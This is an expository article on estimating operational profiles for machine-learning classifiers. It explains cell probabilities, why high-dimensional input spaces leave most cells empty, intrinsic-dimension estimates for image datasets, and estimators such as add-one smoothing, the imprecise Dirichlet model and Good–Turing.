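# Estimating how often each region of a high-dimensional input space occurs in use

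## What an operational profile is and why each cell needs a probability

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in actual use. The term comes from software reliability engineering, the study of how often programs fail. Researchers now also apply it to machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. How often a classifier fails depends on which regions of the input space it makes mistakes in and on the probability that the operational profile assigns to those regions.

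A *demand* is one input on which the system must act, such as one image to classify. All possible demands form the *input space*. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, this space has 784 dimensions, one per pixel. An analyst divides the input space into small, non-overlapping regions called *cells*. The *cell probability*, p_i, is the chance that the next demand falls in cell i. The *cell failure rate*, λ_i, is the chance that the model is wrong on a demand from that cell. The *failure probability per demand*, λ, is the chance that the model fails on the next demand, and it equals the sum of p_i × λ_i over all cells. Papers on classifiers often call p_i the "pooled OP", λ_i the "unastuteness" of a cell, and λ the probability of misclassification per input.

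### The profile in software engineering

The idea predates its use on classifiers by decades. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, noted that any nontrivial program accepts far more input combinations than anyone could try, and that a combination that works may differ by a single bit from one that fails. In their statistical approach, the tester lists the inputs with their relative frequencies in use, draws test cases in those proportions, and then makes a claim about future failures with a stated level of confidence.

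John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, wrote the standard account of the profile a few years later. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined it as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". He argued for it partly on the grounds that if the schedule forces a team to stop testing and ship, a team that has followed the profile will at least have tested the most-used operations most. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traced the concept to a 1987 book he had written with colleagues, which used it to make tests realistic enough for the measured reliability to be meaningful.

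In its original form, an operational profile is a short table of operations and their probabilities. A teaching example from Musa (1999) covers a system that handles telephone calls. An answered voice call to someone without a pager has probability 0.18, the same call unanswered has 0.17, and a fax call has 0.15. Those three operations make up half of all use, and the remaining rows bring the total to 1.

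An engineer can write such a table because a telephone system has a modest number of named operations. Nobody can list everything a camera might capture for a classifier, so the profile uses cells instead of operations.

An operational profile has to give the probability of each *combination* of input values, because the variables can depend on each other. A cell is a region of such combinations, so each cell needs a probability. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, illustrates this with a program that admits hospital patients. Suppose 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant. A tester who multiplies the two figures will make 4.5% of the test cases pregnant men. Pixels in an image depend even more heavily on their neighbours, so a profile that described each pixel's brightness separately would describe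 mostly noise.

### Why reliability depends on use

A program that fails on some input will fail on it again until someone repairs the program. Strigini and Littlewood point out that these failures still look random because nobody knows exactly which inputs trigger them or which inputs will come next. The inputs depend on how people use the program, so two installations of the same operating system can differ greatly in reliability.

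The same manual defines the "size" of a fault as the probability that a demand drawn from the profile will trigger it. Sizes vary enormously. In a 1984 study of IBM software, Edward Adams found that about 30% of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao (2026) calculates in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. The number of bugs is therefore a poor measure of reliability, and so is the number of places where a classifier goes wrong.

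A small invented case makes the point for classifiers. Take a model that reads road signs, and divide its inputs into just two cells, daylight images and night images. Its failure rate is 0.001 in the first and 0.05 in the second. One fleet of cars drives almost entirely by day, so that 99% of its images are daylight images:

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.00149$$

Another fleet takes 20% of its images at night:

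$$0.80 \times 0.001 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.0108$$

With the same model, the second fleet sees about seven times as many failures as the first, roughly 108 in 10,000 images compared with 15. Night images cause a third of the failures in the first fleet and 93% in the second. The plain average of the two cell failure rates, 0.0255, overstates the failure rate of both fleets.

Measured differences between kinds of input can be just as wide. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and 10% resembled the second, the model would answer about 87% of them correctly, compared with about 59% if the proportions were reversed.

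### From an integral to a weighted sum

The road-sign sum is a special case of a general formula. Let f(x) be the density of the operational profile at input x, and let I(x) equal 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability per demand is then the share of the profile that lies on misclassified inputs:

$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\, f(x)\, dx$$

where 𝒳 is the whole input space. Now divide 𝒳 into m cells, c_1 to c_m, that do not overlap and leave no gaps. The integral over the whole space equals the sum of the integrals over the cells:

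$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \int_{c_i} I(x)\, f(x)\, dx$$

For each cell, define

$$p_i = \int_{c_i} f(x)\, dx \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{1}{p_i}\int_{c_i} I(x)\, f(x)\, dx$$

The first is the chance that a demand lands in the cell. The second is the chance of a failure given that it has landed there. Their product is exactly the cell's integral in the sum above, so

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\, \lambda_i$$

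A cell with p_i = 0 contributes nothing and can be left out. The formula is exact for any division into cells, coarse or fine, but estimating the p_i and λ_i from data introduces approximation.

The density f also appears in the definition of λ_i, because a cell's failure rate is an average over the demands inside the cell, weighted by how often each occurs. The road-sign example therefore depends on both fleets meeting the same mixture of night images. If the second fleet's nights are mostly rainy and the first fleet's are mostly clear, the figure of 0.05 does not apply to the second fleet. Strigini and Littlewood set the same condition when they apply the weighted average to a spacecraft's modes of operation, such as launch, orbit and landing. An engineer can compute the reliability for a new mission without new tests if the reliability within each mode stays the same and the engineer knows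 the share of time in each mode. If the reliabilities stay the same but the engineer doesn't know the shares, the overall reliability could be anywhere between that of the best mode and that of the worst. For the road-sign model, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.05, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

### Density and probability

The profile f(x) is a density, so it gives probability per unit of volume and must be multiplied by a volume to give a probability. The literature is sometimes loose about this distinction. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) first describes the profile as returning the probability that x is the next input, and then as a probability density. Only the second description is right in a continuous space, because any single point there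 has probability zero.

Their running example shows the conversion. Its inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and its cells are squares with sides of 0.004, so each cell has an area of 0.000016. If demands were spread evenly, the density would be 1 everywhere and each of the 62,500 cells would have probability 0.000016. Where the density is 5, a cell has probability 5 × 0.000016 = 0.00008. The density can be 5 even though no probability can exceed 1. Density also depends on the units. If the coordinates run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, every area grows by a factor of 10,000 and every density shrinks by the same factor, so the cell probabilities don't change.

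The probability p_i is the integral of the density over the cell. Zhao and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the density at the cell's centre by the cell's volume. This is accurate as long as the density hardly changes across the cell.

### The four steps of the reliability model

A tester who can draw labelled demands directly from the profile does not need cells, because the share of failures in the sample estimates λ. But this takes a lot of data. At a failure probability of 0.00149, a tester needs about 6,700 labelled demands to see ten failures on average. Such a test also doesn't check whether the model keeps giving the right answer when an image changes very slightly. This evidence matters a great deal for neural networks, many of which give wrong answers after such changes.

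Zhao and colleagues designed their model to bring this second kind of evidence into the estimate. The tester generates large numbers of slightly altered inputs, so the number of tests in any region reflects the tester's effort and has nothing to do with use. The cell probabilities put the proportions right again. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, present an extended version of the model in four steps:

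1. Divide the input space into cells.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell from a dataset that stands in for actual use. They do this with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps.
3. Estimate the failure rate of each cell. This means settling on the correct label for the cell, drawing random inputs from inside it, and counting how many the model gets wrong.
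4. Multiply each cell's probability by its failure rate and add up the products, carrying the uncertainty of the separate estimates into an upper bound on the total.

The cells have to be small because step 3 requires one correct label for everything in a cell. Both papers rely on the observation that images of different classes in real datasets always lie at least some minimum distance apart, so a cell smaller than that should never contain two classes. In the running example, the estimated limit on cell size was 0.004013, so the cells have size 0.004.

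The label has to be correct, because consistent predictions can still be wrong. A classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly stable under small changes but useless. For a cell that contains data, the label comes from the data. If a cell contains two classes, the model sets its failure rate to 1, the most pessimistic value. A cell without data gets its label from a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions inside it. This is a weak point, because if the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the majority label will be wrong too and the estimated failure rate will be near zero. Zhao and colleagues accept that the vote rests on a strong assumption and suggest that people may have to label the worst regions.

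Step 3 also needs a rule for how demands are spread within a cell, for the reason given in the derivation. The two papers assume an even spread, on the grounds that nearly identical inputs differ only by noise. This assumption is plausible for sensor noise but less so for gradual changes in lighting. Zhao and colleagues leave its justification to each application's safety argument.

On the running example, a two-class problem set as a public challenge by the rail company Siemens Mobility, the average cell failure rate is 0.002982 when every cell counts equally. Weighting each cell by its probability raises the estimate to 0.004891, about 64% higher. The estimate rises because the model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, which runs near the middle of the square, where demands are most common. On a second artificial dataset, with demands spread almost evenly,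 the unweighted and weighted estimates are close, at 0.008025 and 0.008290.

These problems are two-dimensional and small enough for a computer to go through every cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the four steps work for images only with substantial changes.

### What the estimate is for

A classifier is usually one part of a larger system, and the engineers responsible for that system need a reliability figure for each part. Strigini and Littlewood describe this as a budget of acceptable unreliability for the whole system, which the designer divides among the components. Dong and colleagues work through the procedure for an autonomous underwater vehicle. A team of specialists first carries out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could depart from its intended behaviour, which produces a list of dangerous events. A fault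 tree then connects each event to the component failures that could cause it, such as a misclassification by the vision system. Engineers can use the tree to calculate the event's probability from the classifier's λ, or to work back from a tolerable probability for the event to the largest λ they can accept. In both cases the estimate becomes part of a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

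Some misclassifications don't belong in that calculation. If the inputs represent traffic lights, reading red as green is dangerous, while reading green as red is mostly a nuisance. To account for this in the weighted sum, the analyst can count only the dangerous errors in each λ_i and leave the p_i unchanged.

Choosing whose profile to use is harder. Suppose the fault tree sets a limit of 0.005 failures per image for the road-sign model. The daytime fleet's failure rate, 0.00149, is well inside the limit, but the other fleet's, 0.0108, is more than twice the limit. If both fleets take equally many images, the average is about 0.0061, and the model would be rejected even for the daytime fleet, where it is good enough. Strigini and Littlewood met the same problem with control systems installed in several plants. An average over all plants works well for predicting the total yearly cost of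 failures. But for a dangerous plant that needs its own operating licence, they call the average profile useless, and the assessor has to estimate that plant's own profile.

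## How many cells there are and how few are ever observed

The running example has 62,500 cells because 250 fit along each edge of its unit square. If each axis has length L and each cell has side s, a space of d dimensions contains

$$\left(\frac{L}{s}\right)^{d}$$

cells, so every further dimension multiplies the count by L/s.

Zhao and colleagues also tried their model on images, first compressing each image into a short code. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, the codes have eight numbers and the cells have side 0.1. If each number runs from −3 to 3, every axis has 60 intervals and the space has 60⁸ cells, about 1.7 × 10¹⁴. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they used 16 numbers and a side of 0.125, which gives 48¹⁶ cells over the same range, about 8 × 10²⁶.

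Compression makes the cell probabilities easier to learn, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it does not reduce the number of cells that need testing. The tests make small changes to pixels, so they have to take place in the original pixel space, which has far more cells. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues chose a cell size of 0.1 for these images, just under their estimate of 0.106 for the separation between classes. Dividing each of the 3,072 axes into ten intervals gives 10³⁰⁷² cells. Larger cells would risk mixing two classes and wouldn't help much. Even splitting each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image into just "dark" and "light" gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, about 10²³⁶.

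MNIST has 60,000 training images, which can occupy at most 60,000 cells. Even in the eight-dimensional code space, that is fewer than one cell in a billion.

### The probability in the empty cells

An *empty cell* is one that contains no data points. The share of cells that are empty is a poor measure of reliability, because cells differ so much in probability. Suppose a space has a million cells, and ten equally likely cells account for 99.9% of the probability. After 60,000 demands, all ten will almost certainly contain data, and about 60 demands will have fallen in other cells. More than 99.99% of the cells will be empty, yet together they account for less than 0.1% of the probability. A tester could ignore them unless the target for the failure probability were very low.

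The quantity that matters is the *unseen probability*, the total probability of all the empty cells, which is also the chance that the next demand lands in one of them. Since n observations occupy at most n cells, if no cell has a probability above p_max, the occupied cells have a total probability of at most n × p_max. The unseen probability is therefore at least 1 − n × p_max.

Take a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions, which is an independent bell curve of standard deviation 1 along each axis. Its density is highest at the centre:

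$$(2\pi)^{-8/2} \approx 6.4 \times 10^{-4}$$

A cell of side 0.1 has volume 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸, so no cell can have a probability above 6.4 × 10⁻¹². After 60,000 observations the occupied cells hold at most

$$60{,}000 \times 6.4 \times 10^{-12} \approx 4 \times 10^{-7}$$

of the probability. The next demand will almost surely fall in an empty cell. The expected figure is about sixteen times smaller again, roughly 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, because most points land away from the centre, in cells with lower probabilities. For the next demand to have an even chance of hitting an occupied cell, the dataset would need at least 78 billion observations.

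The same calculation for other numbers of dimensions shows how abruptly this happens. Each added dimension divides the largest cell probability by about 25.

| Dimensions | Largest cell probability | Most that 60,000 occupied cells can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | no useful limit |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | no useful limit |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 15% |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.6% |
| 8 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00004% |

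In two dimensions, the most probable cell would contain about 95 of the 60,000 points, so counting works well. By five dimensions, nearly all the probability lies in cells that contain no points.

These figures, and the pessimistic conclusion they support, depend heavily on how widely we assume real inputs spread compared with the size of a cell. If the codes spread only a sixth as far in every direction, the density at the centre would be 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, times higher. The bound on the occupied cells would then rise from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.65, which no longer rules out much.

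### Whether real images fill the space

Real images do not spread evenly through pixel space. Setting every pixel at random produces static, and practically never a picture of a dog or a ship. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) cite this as one reason to think that natural images lie on or near a *manifold*, a smooth and possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They add that each image has close neighbours, reachable by small changes in brightness or contrast. They also call the manifold hypothesis controversial.

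The *intrinsic dimension* of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on the surface where the data lie. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) includes 698 pictures of a sculpted face among its test cases. Each picture has 4,096 pixels, but only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, so most researchers take the intrinsic dimension to be 3.

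For ordinary photographs nobody knows the factors in advance, and the dimension has to come from the data. Pope and colleagues used the distances between neighbouring images. On a sheet of dimension d, the number of data points within distance r of a given point grows as r^d. Doubling the distance takes in four times as many points when d is 2, but 1,024 times as many when d is 10. In high dimensions a point's nearest neighbours therefore all lie at nearly the same distance from it. Write r₁, r₂ and so on for the distances from an image to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest and so on. The estimate d̂ from k neighbours is then the number whose inverse equals the average logarithm of the ratios between the k-th distance and the shorter ones:

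$$\frac{1}{\hat{d}} = \frac{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}{k-1}$$

If k = 2 and the second neighbour is 10% further away than the first, d̂ is 1/ln(1.1), or about 10.5. An estimate from a single point is very noisy, so Pope and colleagues average the inverses of these estimates over the dataset and invert the result.

"The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning" reports estimated dimensions of 7 to 13 for MNIST and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, with k, the number of nearest neighbors used in the estimate, between 3 and 20. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the estimates are 26 to 43, although each image consists of 150,528 numbers. The method was also tested on pictures of dogs from an image generator with only ten input numbers allowed to vary, and the estimates settled near 10, as they should.

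### Why the estimates disagree

That check is reassuring for a dimension of 10 but less so for 100, because estimates based on neighbour distances tend to be too low when the true dimension is high. The formula assumes that the density is constant around each point. This assumption fails in many dimensions, where a dataset of ordinary size is so sparse that even the nearest neighbours lie far away. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on spheres of up to 20 dimensions, with 1,000 points each, and five underestimated the dimension by more as it rose.

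Differences in contrast can also make dimension estimates too low. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) generated data with a true dimension of 70 and gave the points varying amplitudes, much as photographs vary in contrast. An established estimator that combines distances and angles returned 22.8. After they divided out the amplitudes, it returned 71.9.

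By contrast, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that adding noise raised the dimension estimates from all eight of their methods, and that collecting more data didn't correct this. On 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1, the estimates ranged from 7.9 to 84.7. The highest is suspect because that method can count many tiny variations across hundreds of pixels as extra dimensions. It made a similar error on the sculpted face, where it returned 25.7 instead of 3.

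A newer approach uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by learning to remove noise from them. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) make many slightly noisy copies of an image and record the direction in which the network would move each one. Close to the sheet, these directions point back towards it at right angles to its surface. Subtracting the number of independent directions from the number of pixel values gives the dimension of the sheet. On spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space, the method gave 11 and 51. It requires a well-trained network and noise small enough for the sheet to look flat, and its proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a manifold.

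For MNIST, this method gives much higher dimension estimates than neighbour distances do. Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*, cite 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and say that Pope and colleagues' approach severely underestimates the dimension. In their radio galaxy images, the dimension was also higher for unusual objects. With five neighbours, the distance method gave about 9 for the group most like their reference set and 40 for the group least like it. If that holds for other kinds of image, rare inputs are spread over many more cells than common ones, and a single figure for the whole dataset does not show this.

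The intrinsic dimension of MNIST, one of the most studied datasets in the field, is uncertain by a factor of about ten. I'd treat the neighbour-distance figures mainly as low estimates, since these methods are known to underestimate high dimensions.

### How many cells a thin sheet crosses

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux describe the *box-counting dimension*, which measures how fast the number of boxes needed to cover a set grows as the boxes shrink. If each box is a cell, a sheet of dimension d and roughly unit width has about (1/s)^d cells of side s. The table uses this formula with the estimates above, the cell sizes of Dong and colleagues for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and an assumed side of 0.1 for ImageNet.

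| Images | Source of estimate | Intrinsic dimension | Cell side | Approximate number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pope and colleagues | 7 to 13 | 0.3 | 4,600 to 6.3 million |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 9 | Font-Quer Roset and colleagues | 66 and 152 | 0.3 | 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10⁷⁹ |
| CIFAR-10 | Pope and colleagues | 13 to 26 | 0.1 | 10¹³ to 10²⁶ |
| ImageNet | Pope and colleagues | 26 to 43 | 0.1 | 10²⁶ to 10⁴³ |

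Counting only the cells on the thin sheet eliminates nearly all of CIFAR-10's 10³⁰⁷² cells, but still leaves far too many to fill. Even at the lowest estimate, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would need more than 10,000 years to record one picture per cell. MNIST's 60,000 images could in principle cover all 4,600 cells if the dataset's dimension were 7, but could occupy only about 1% of the cells if it were 13, and practically none if it were 66.

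Even these counts are probably too low, because a sheet that runs at an angle to the grid cuts through many more cells than its dimension suggests. For example, if a CIFAR-10 image brightens steadily from almost black to almost white, only brightness varies, so the images form a line and the formula gives ten cells. But each of the 3,072 values crosses nine cell walls, and if the values start at slightly different levels, they cross at different times. The line can then pass through as many as 27,649 cells.

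Sensor noise thickens the sheet. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) notes that the manifold hypothesis cannot hold for independent variables, and sensor noise is close to independent from one pixel to the next. Suppose a camera photographs the same still scene twice, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 on every value. If cells have sides of 0.1 and brightness levels are spread evenly relative to the cell walls, each value has about an 11% chance of falling on different sides of a wall in the two pictures. On average, about 350 of the 3,072 values will do so. The chance that none do, which would put both pictures in the same cell, is about 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

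### Cells that are impossible and cells that are merely unseen

A cell can be empty because no real input could fall there, or because the dataset is too small to include one that does. Dong and colleagues expect some empty cells to fill as operational data accumulate, but most to stay empty forever, because few small cells correspond to physically plausible images and even fewer to images that a given application could produce. For simplicity, their model treats all empty cells alike.

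A cell of pure static has a p_i of zero or nearly zero, so its failure rate is irrelevant to the weighted sum. A cell containing a road sign in thick fog may have a tiny p_i, but there are so many such cells that together they can hold most of the probability. Both kinds of cell have a count of zero, so counts cannot distinguish them. Statistical methods can estimate the total probability of the unseen cells from the counts, but cannot identify which of those cells hold it.

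Kernel density estimation gives every empty cell a probability, but the round bump it places on each data point extends off the sheet where the data lie as readily as along it. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, any probability given to impossible cells is taken from possible ones. Mixing possible and impossible cells distorts the unweighted average cell failure rate even more. If an analyst could compute that average over all 10³⁰⁷² cells of CIFAR-10, and only 10²⁶ of them were plausible, it would almost entirely measure how the classifier behaves on images of static.

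Knowledge of the application can rule out some inputs. An underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines, for example, will not encounter a snow-covered street. Static is harder to rule out, because a damaged sensor or a corrupted transmission can produce images that no scene could. Such images count as demands only if the system must act on them.

A low intrinsic dimension does not show where in the input space the data lie. *Cryo-em images are intrinsically low dimensional* (2025) reports that simulated and experimental electron-microscope images of frozen molecules both lie on low-dimensional manifolds, but this did not establish whether the two manifolds were near each other. A separate comparison of densities, with 17,000 images from each set, showed that the simulated images covered the experimental ones well, but the experimental images did not fully cover the simulated ones. An analyst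 with only the experimental images would find some of the simulator's cells empty and could not tell from those images whether a real molecule could ever produce an image in those cells.

A small intrinsic dimension is even easier to misread when the data are video. *3L-D* (2026), which presents a collection of low-light recordings, reports a lower intrinsic dimension for its frames than for standard image datasets, as one would expect when consecutive frames are so similar. A recording of one night's drive may occupy a small region of the input space only because the car met few situations that night. If it rained the next night, the car's inputs would fall in cells that the first recording left empty.

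## Counting field data cell by cell

The most direct way to estimate cell probabilities is to record inputs in the field and count how many fall in each cell. If a log holds M demands and m_i of them fall in cell i, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{m_i}{M}$$

If the demands are independent draws from the operational profile, the counts follow a *multinomial distribution*, the distribution of the tallies when each draw lands in one of several categories with fixed probabilities. The estimate is then correct on average, and its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

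$$\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{M}}$$

In a log of 1,000 demands, a cell with 200 demands has an estimated probability of 0.200 with a standard error of about 0.013, or 6% of the estimate. A cell with 10 demands has an estimated probability of 0.010 with a standard error of about 0.003, or 31%. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the cell's count, so an analyst who wants it to be 10% needs about 100 demands in that cell.

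The pictures in a camera log are rarely independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 108,000 in an hour, but the weather and the type of road may change only two or three times in that period. Treating the pictures as 108,000 independent draws gives a standard error that is far too small.

An empty cell gets an estimate of zero, and the error formula then gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate is certain. A cell with probability 0.003 has a 5% chance of staying empty through 1,000 draws, so an empty cell in a log of that size could easily have a probability of 0.001 or 0.002.

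A weight of zero also removes the cell's failures from the weighted sum. In the daytime fleet of the road-sign example, night images are 1% of images but account for a third of the failures. A log of 100 images from that fleet has a 37% chance of containing no night images, in which case the estimated failure probability is 0.001 instead of 0.00149.

### Adding to every count

One repair is to add something to every count, so that no cell ends up at zero. The earliest version appears to be Laplace's "add one" estimator of 1814, according to *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011). With K cells in all, it gives each cell the probability

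$$\frac{m_i + 1}{M + K}$$

This does little harm when K is small. With 32 cells and 1,000 demands, the estimate for an empty cell is 1/1,032, or about 0.001, and the estimate for a cell with 200 demands drops from 0.200 to 0.195.

When K is huge, the added ones swamp the data. The eight-number codes for MNIST digits had about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ cells. Even if each of the 60,000 images has a cell to itself, those cells together get only

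$$\frac{60{,}000 \times 2}{1.7 \times 10^{14}} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

of the probability, and the empty cells get the rest. Each occupied cell counts for exactly twice as much as an empty one. The estimated profile is practically flat, and the weighted sum turns back into the average cell failure rate.

Add-one smoothing is a special case of a Bayesian calculation. The analyst first describes what they believe about the cell probabilities with a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. It has a prior mean t_i for each cell and a prior weight s, which works like a number of imaginary observations. After the data come in, as Troffaes and Coolen, in *On the use of the imprecise Dirichlet model with fault trees*, show, the expected probability of cell i is

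$$\frac{m_i + s\,t_i}{M + s}$$

Add-one smoothing sets s equal to K and every t_i to 1/K. A smaller s stops the prior from swamping the data, but the total probability of the empty cells still depends on the chosen s. If nearly all cells are empty and the prior treats all cells equally, that total is about s/(M + s). With M = 60,000 images, it is 10% for s = 6,667 and 50% for s = 60,000. These values are the same whether the images fall into ten cells or 60,000, so the analyst has assumed the unseen probability rather than estimated it.

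### Giving each cell an interval

The statistician Peter Walley proposed the *imprecise Dirichlet model* in 1996 for people who have no good grounds for choosing the prior means. The analyst fixes s and lets the means take every possible value. At one extreme, cell i gets none of the prior weight, and at the other it gets all of it. Its expected probability therefore lies between

$$\frac{m_i}{M+s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{m_i+s}{M+s}$$

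For M = 1,000 and s = 2, the intervals are as follows.

| Demands in the cell | Plain estimate | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0120 |
| 200 | 0.2000 | 0.1996 | 0.2016 |

Every interval is 0.002 wide. The intervals show how much the choice of prior means matters and leave out sampling error, so they are not confidence intervals. For the cell with 200 demands, the standard error is 0.013, about six times the width of the interval.

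Coolen and Utkin, in *Imprecise Reliability*, report that Walley recommended s = 1 or s = 2 because the results then agree with standard non-Bayesian methods. They add that the model is "not undisputed".

The model is attractive because its formula doesn't include K, so an empty cell gets an upper limit of 0.002 whether there are 32 cells or 1.7 × 10¹⁴. But the empty cells together also have a count of zero, so the whole group gets the same upper limit as a single empty cell, s/(M + s). With 60,000 images and s = 2, that limit is 0.000033. This can be far too low for the group, since the empty cells in the previous section's eight-dimensional normal distribution together held more than 99.9999% of the probability.

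The model fails this badly because its prior weight, s, is small. If s = 2 and the prior spreads that weight evenly over a vast number of cells, 60,000 draws should land in only about 21 different cells. If they land in 60,000 different cells, that is overwhelming evidence against the prior, and varying the cells' prior means does not fix the mismatch. The model suits a short list of categories, most of which already contain data.

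Coolen and Utkin also describe nonparametric predictive inference, whose results do depend on how varied the data are. In their example, a manufacturer has recorded 200 product failures. The upper probability that the next failure has a new cause is 5/200 if the recorded failures had 5 different causes, and 25/200 if they had 25. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives 2/202 in both cases.

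### Estimating the unseen probability

The Good–Turing estimate gives the unseen probability as a single number. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. It is the share of observations that are alone in their cell. If Φ₁ is the number of cells that hold exactly one observation, the estimate is

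$$\hat{U} = \frac{\Phi_1}{M}$$

Comparing each observation with the other M − 1 shows why this works. If none of them share its cell, the observation came from a cell that they had missed. The fraction of observations that are alone in their cells is Φ₁/M. On average, this equals the unseen probability after M − 1 observations, which is nearly the same as after M. The small remaining bias falls in proportion to 1/M, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017).

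Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give a small example in which they put the same question to a language model 15 times and sorted the answers by meaning. One meaning came up eight times, two came up twice each, and three came up once each. The estimate is 3/15, or 0.20, and the true value is 0.21.

The close match is partly luck. If one of the three lone answers had repeated the most common one, the estimate would have been 2/15, or 0.13. Vipulanandan and colleagues call this sensitivity "fragility" and correct for it by moving the estimate towards one half, more strongly when lone observations account for more of the probability. In the example, the correction raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.2037. In a reliability assessment, the correction is cautious when it raises a low estimate, but not when it lowers a high one such as 0.9.

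Larger samples give much steadier estimates. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* puts the worst-case expected squared error over all possible distributions between 0.608/M and 0.618/M for M observations. The typical error is therefore at most about 0.025 with 1,000 observations and 0.003 with 60,000.

If each of the 60,000 images falls in its own cell, the estimate is 60,000/60,000, or 1. In a case like the eight-dimensional normal distribution, this is almost exactly right. The same theory estimates the total probability of the cells that hold exactly one observation as about 2Φ₂/M, where Φ₂ is the number of cells that hold two. Here no cell holds two, so that estimate is zero, and the images provide no measurable information about the probability of any individual cell.

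An intermediate value is more useful. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 demands are alone in their cells, so the unseen probability is about 0.05 and the occupied cells account for the remaining 0.95. If the model fails on 0.2% of demands from the occupied cells, those cells contribute 0.0019 to the failure probability. The empty cells could add anything from 0 to 0.05, depending on their failure rates, which can't be estimated from the log.

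Counts of rare cells can also help an analyst decide whether to collect more data. A companion formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new cells a further tM observations would reach:

$$t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \dots$$

where Φ₃ is the number of cells holding three observations, and so on. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that it works well up to t = 1, a doubling of the data, and can become unstable beyond that. If all 60,000 images are alone, it predicts that another 60,000 would open 60,000 new cells, so doubling the dataset would leave the analyst no better off.

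### Sorting a log by named conditions

Counting works if there are few enough cells. An analyst can define cells by named conditions, such as weather, road type or the kind of task a user sets, instead of cutting pixel space into tiny cubes. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) combines five conditions with two values each: clear or adverse weather, highway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and speed up to 50 or above 50. This gives 2⁵ = 32 cells, so a log of 1,000 independent demands would have about 31 per cell on average.

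Counting requires first sorting the log into cells, and raw recordings seldom come with labels. *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data* (Han, Karbowski and colleagues, 2025) uses one reading per second from 1,875 Hyundai cars in the United States, covering 63,517 trips and just over a million kilometres. To protect the drivers' privacy, the data identified locations only by state.

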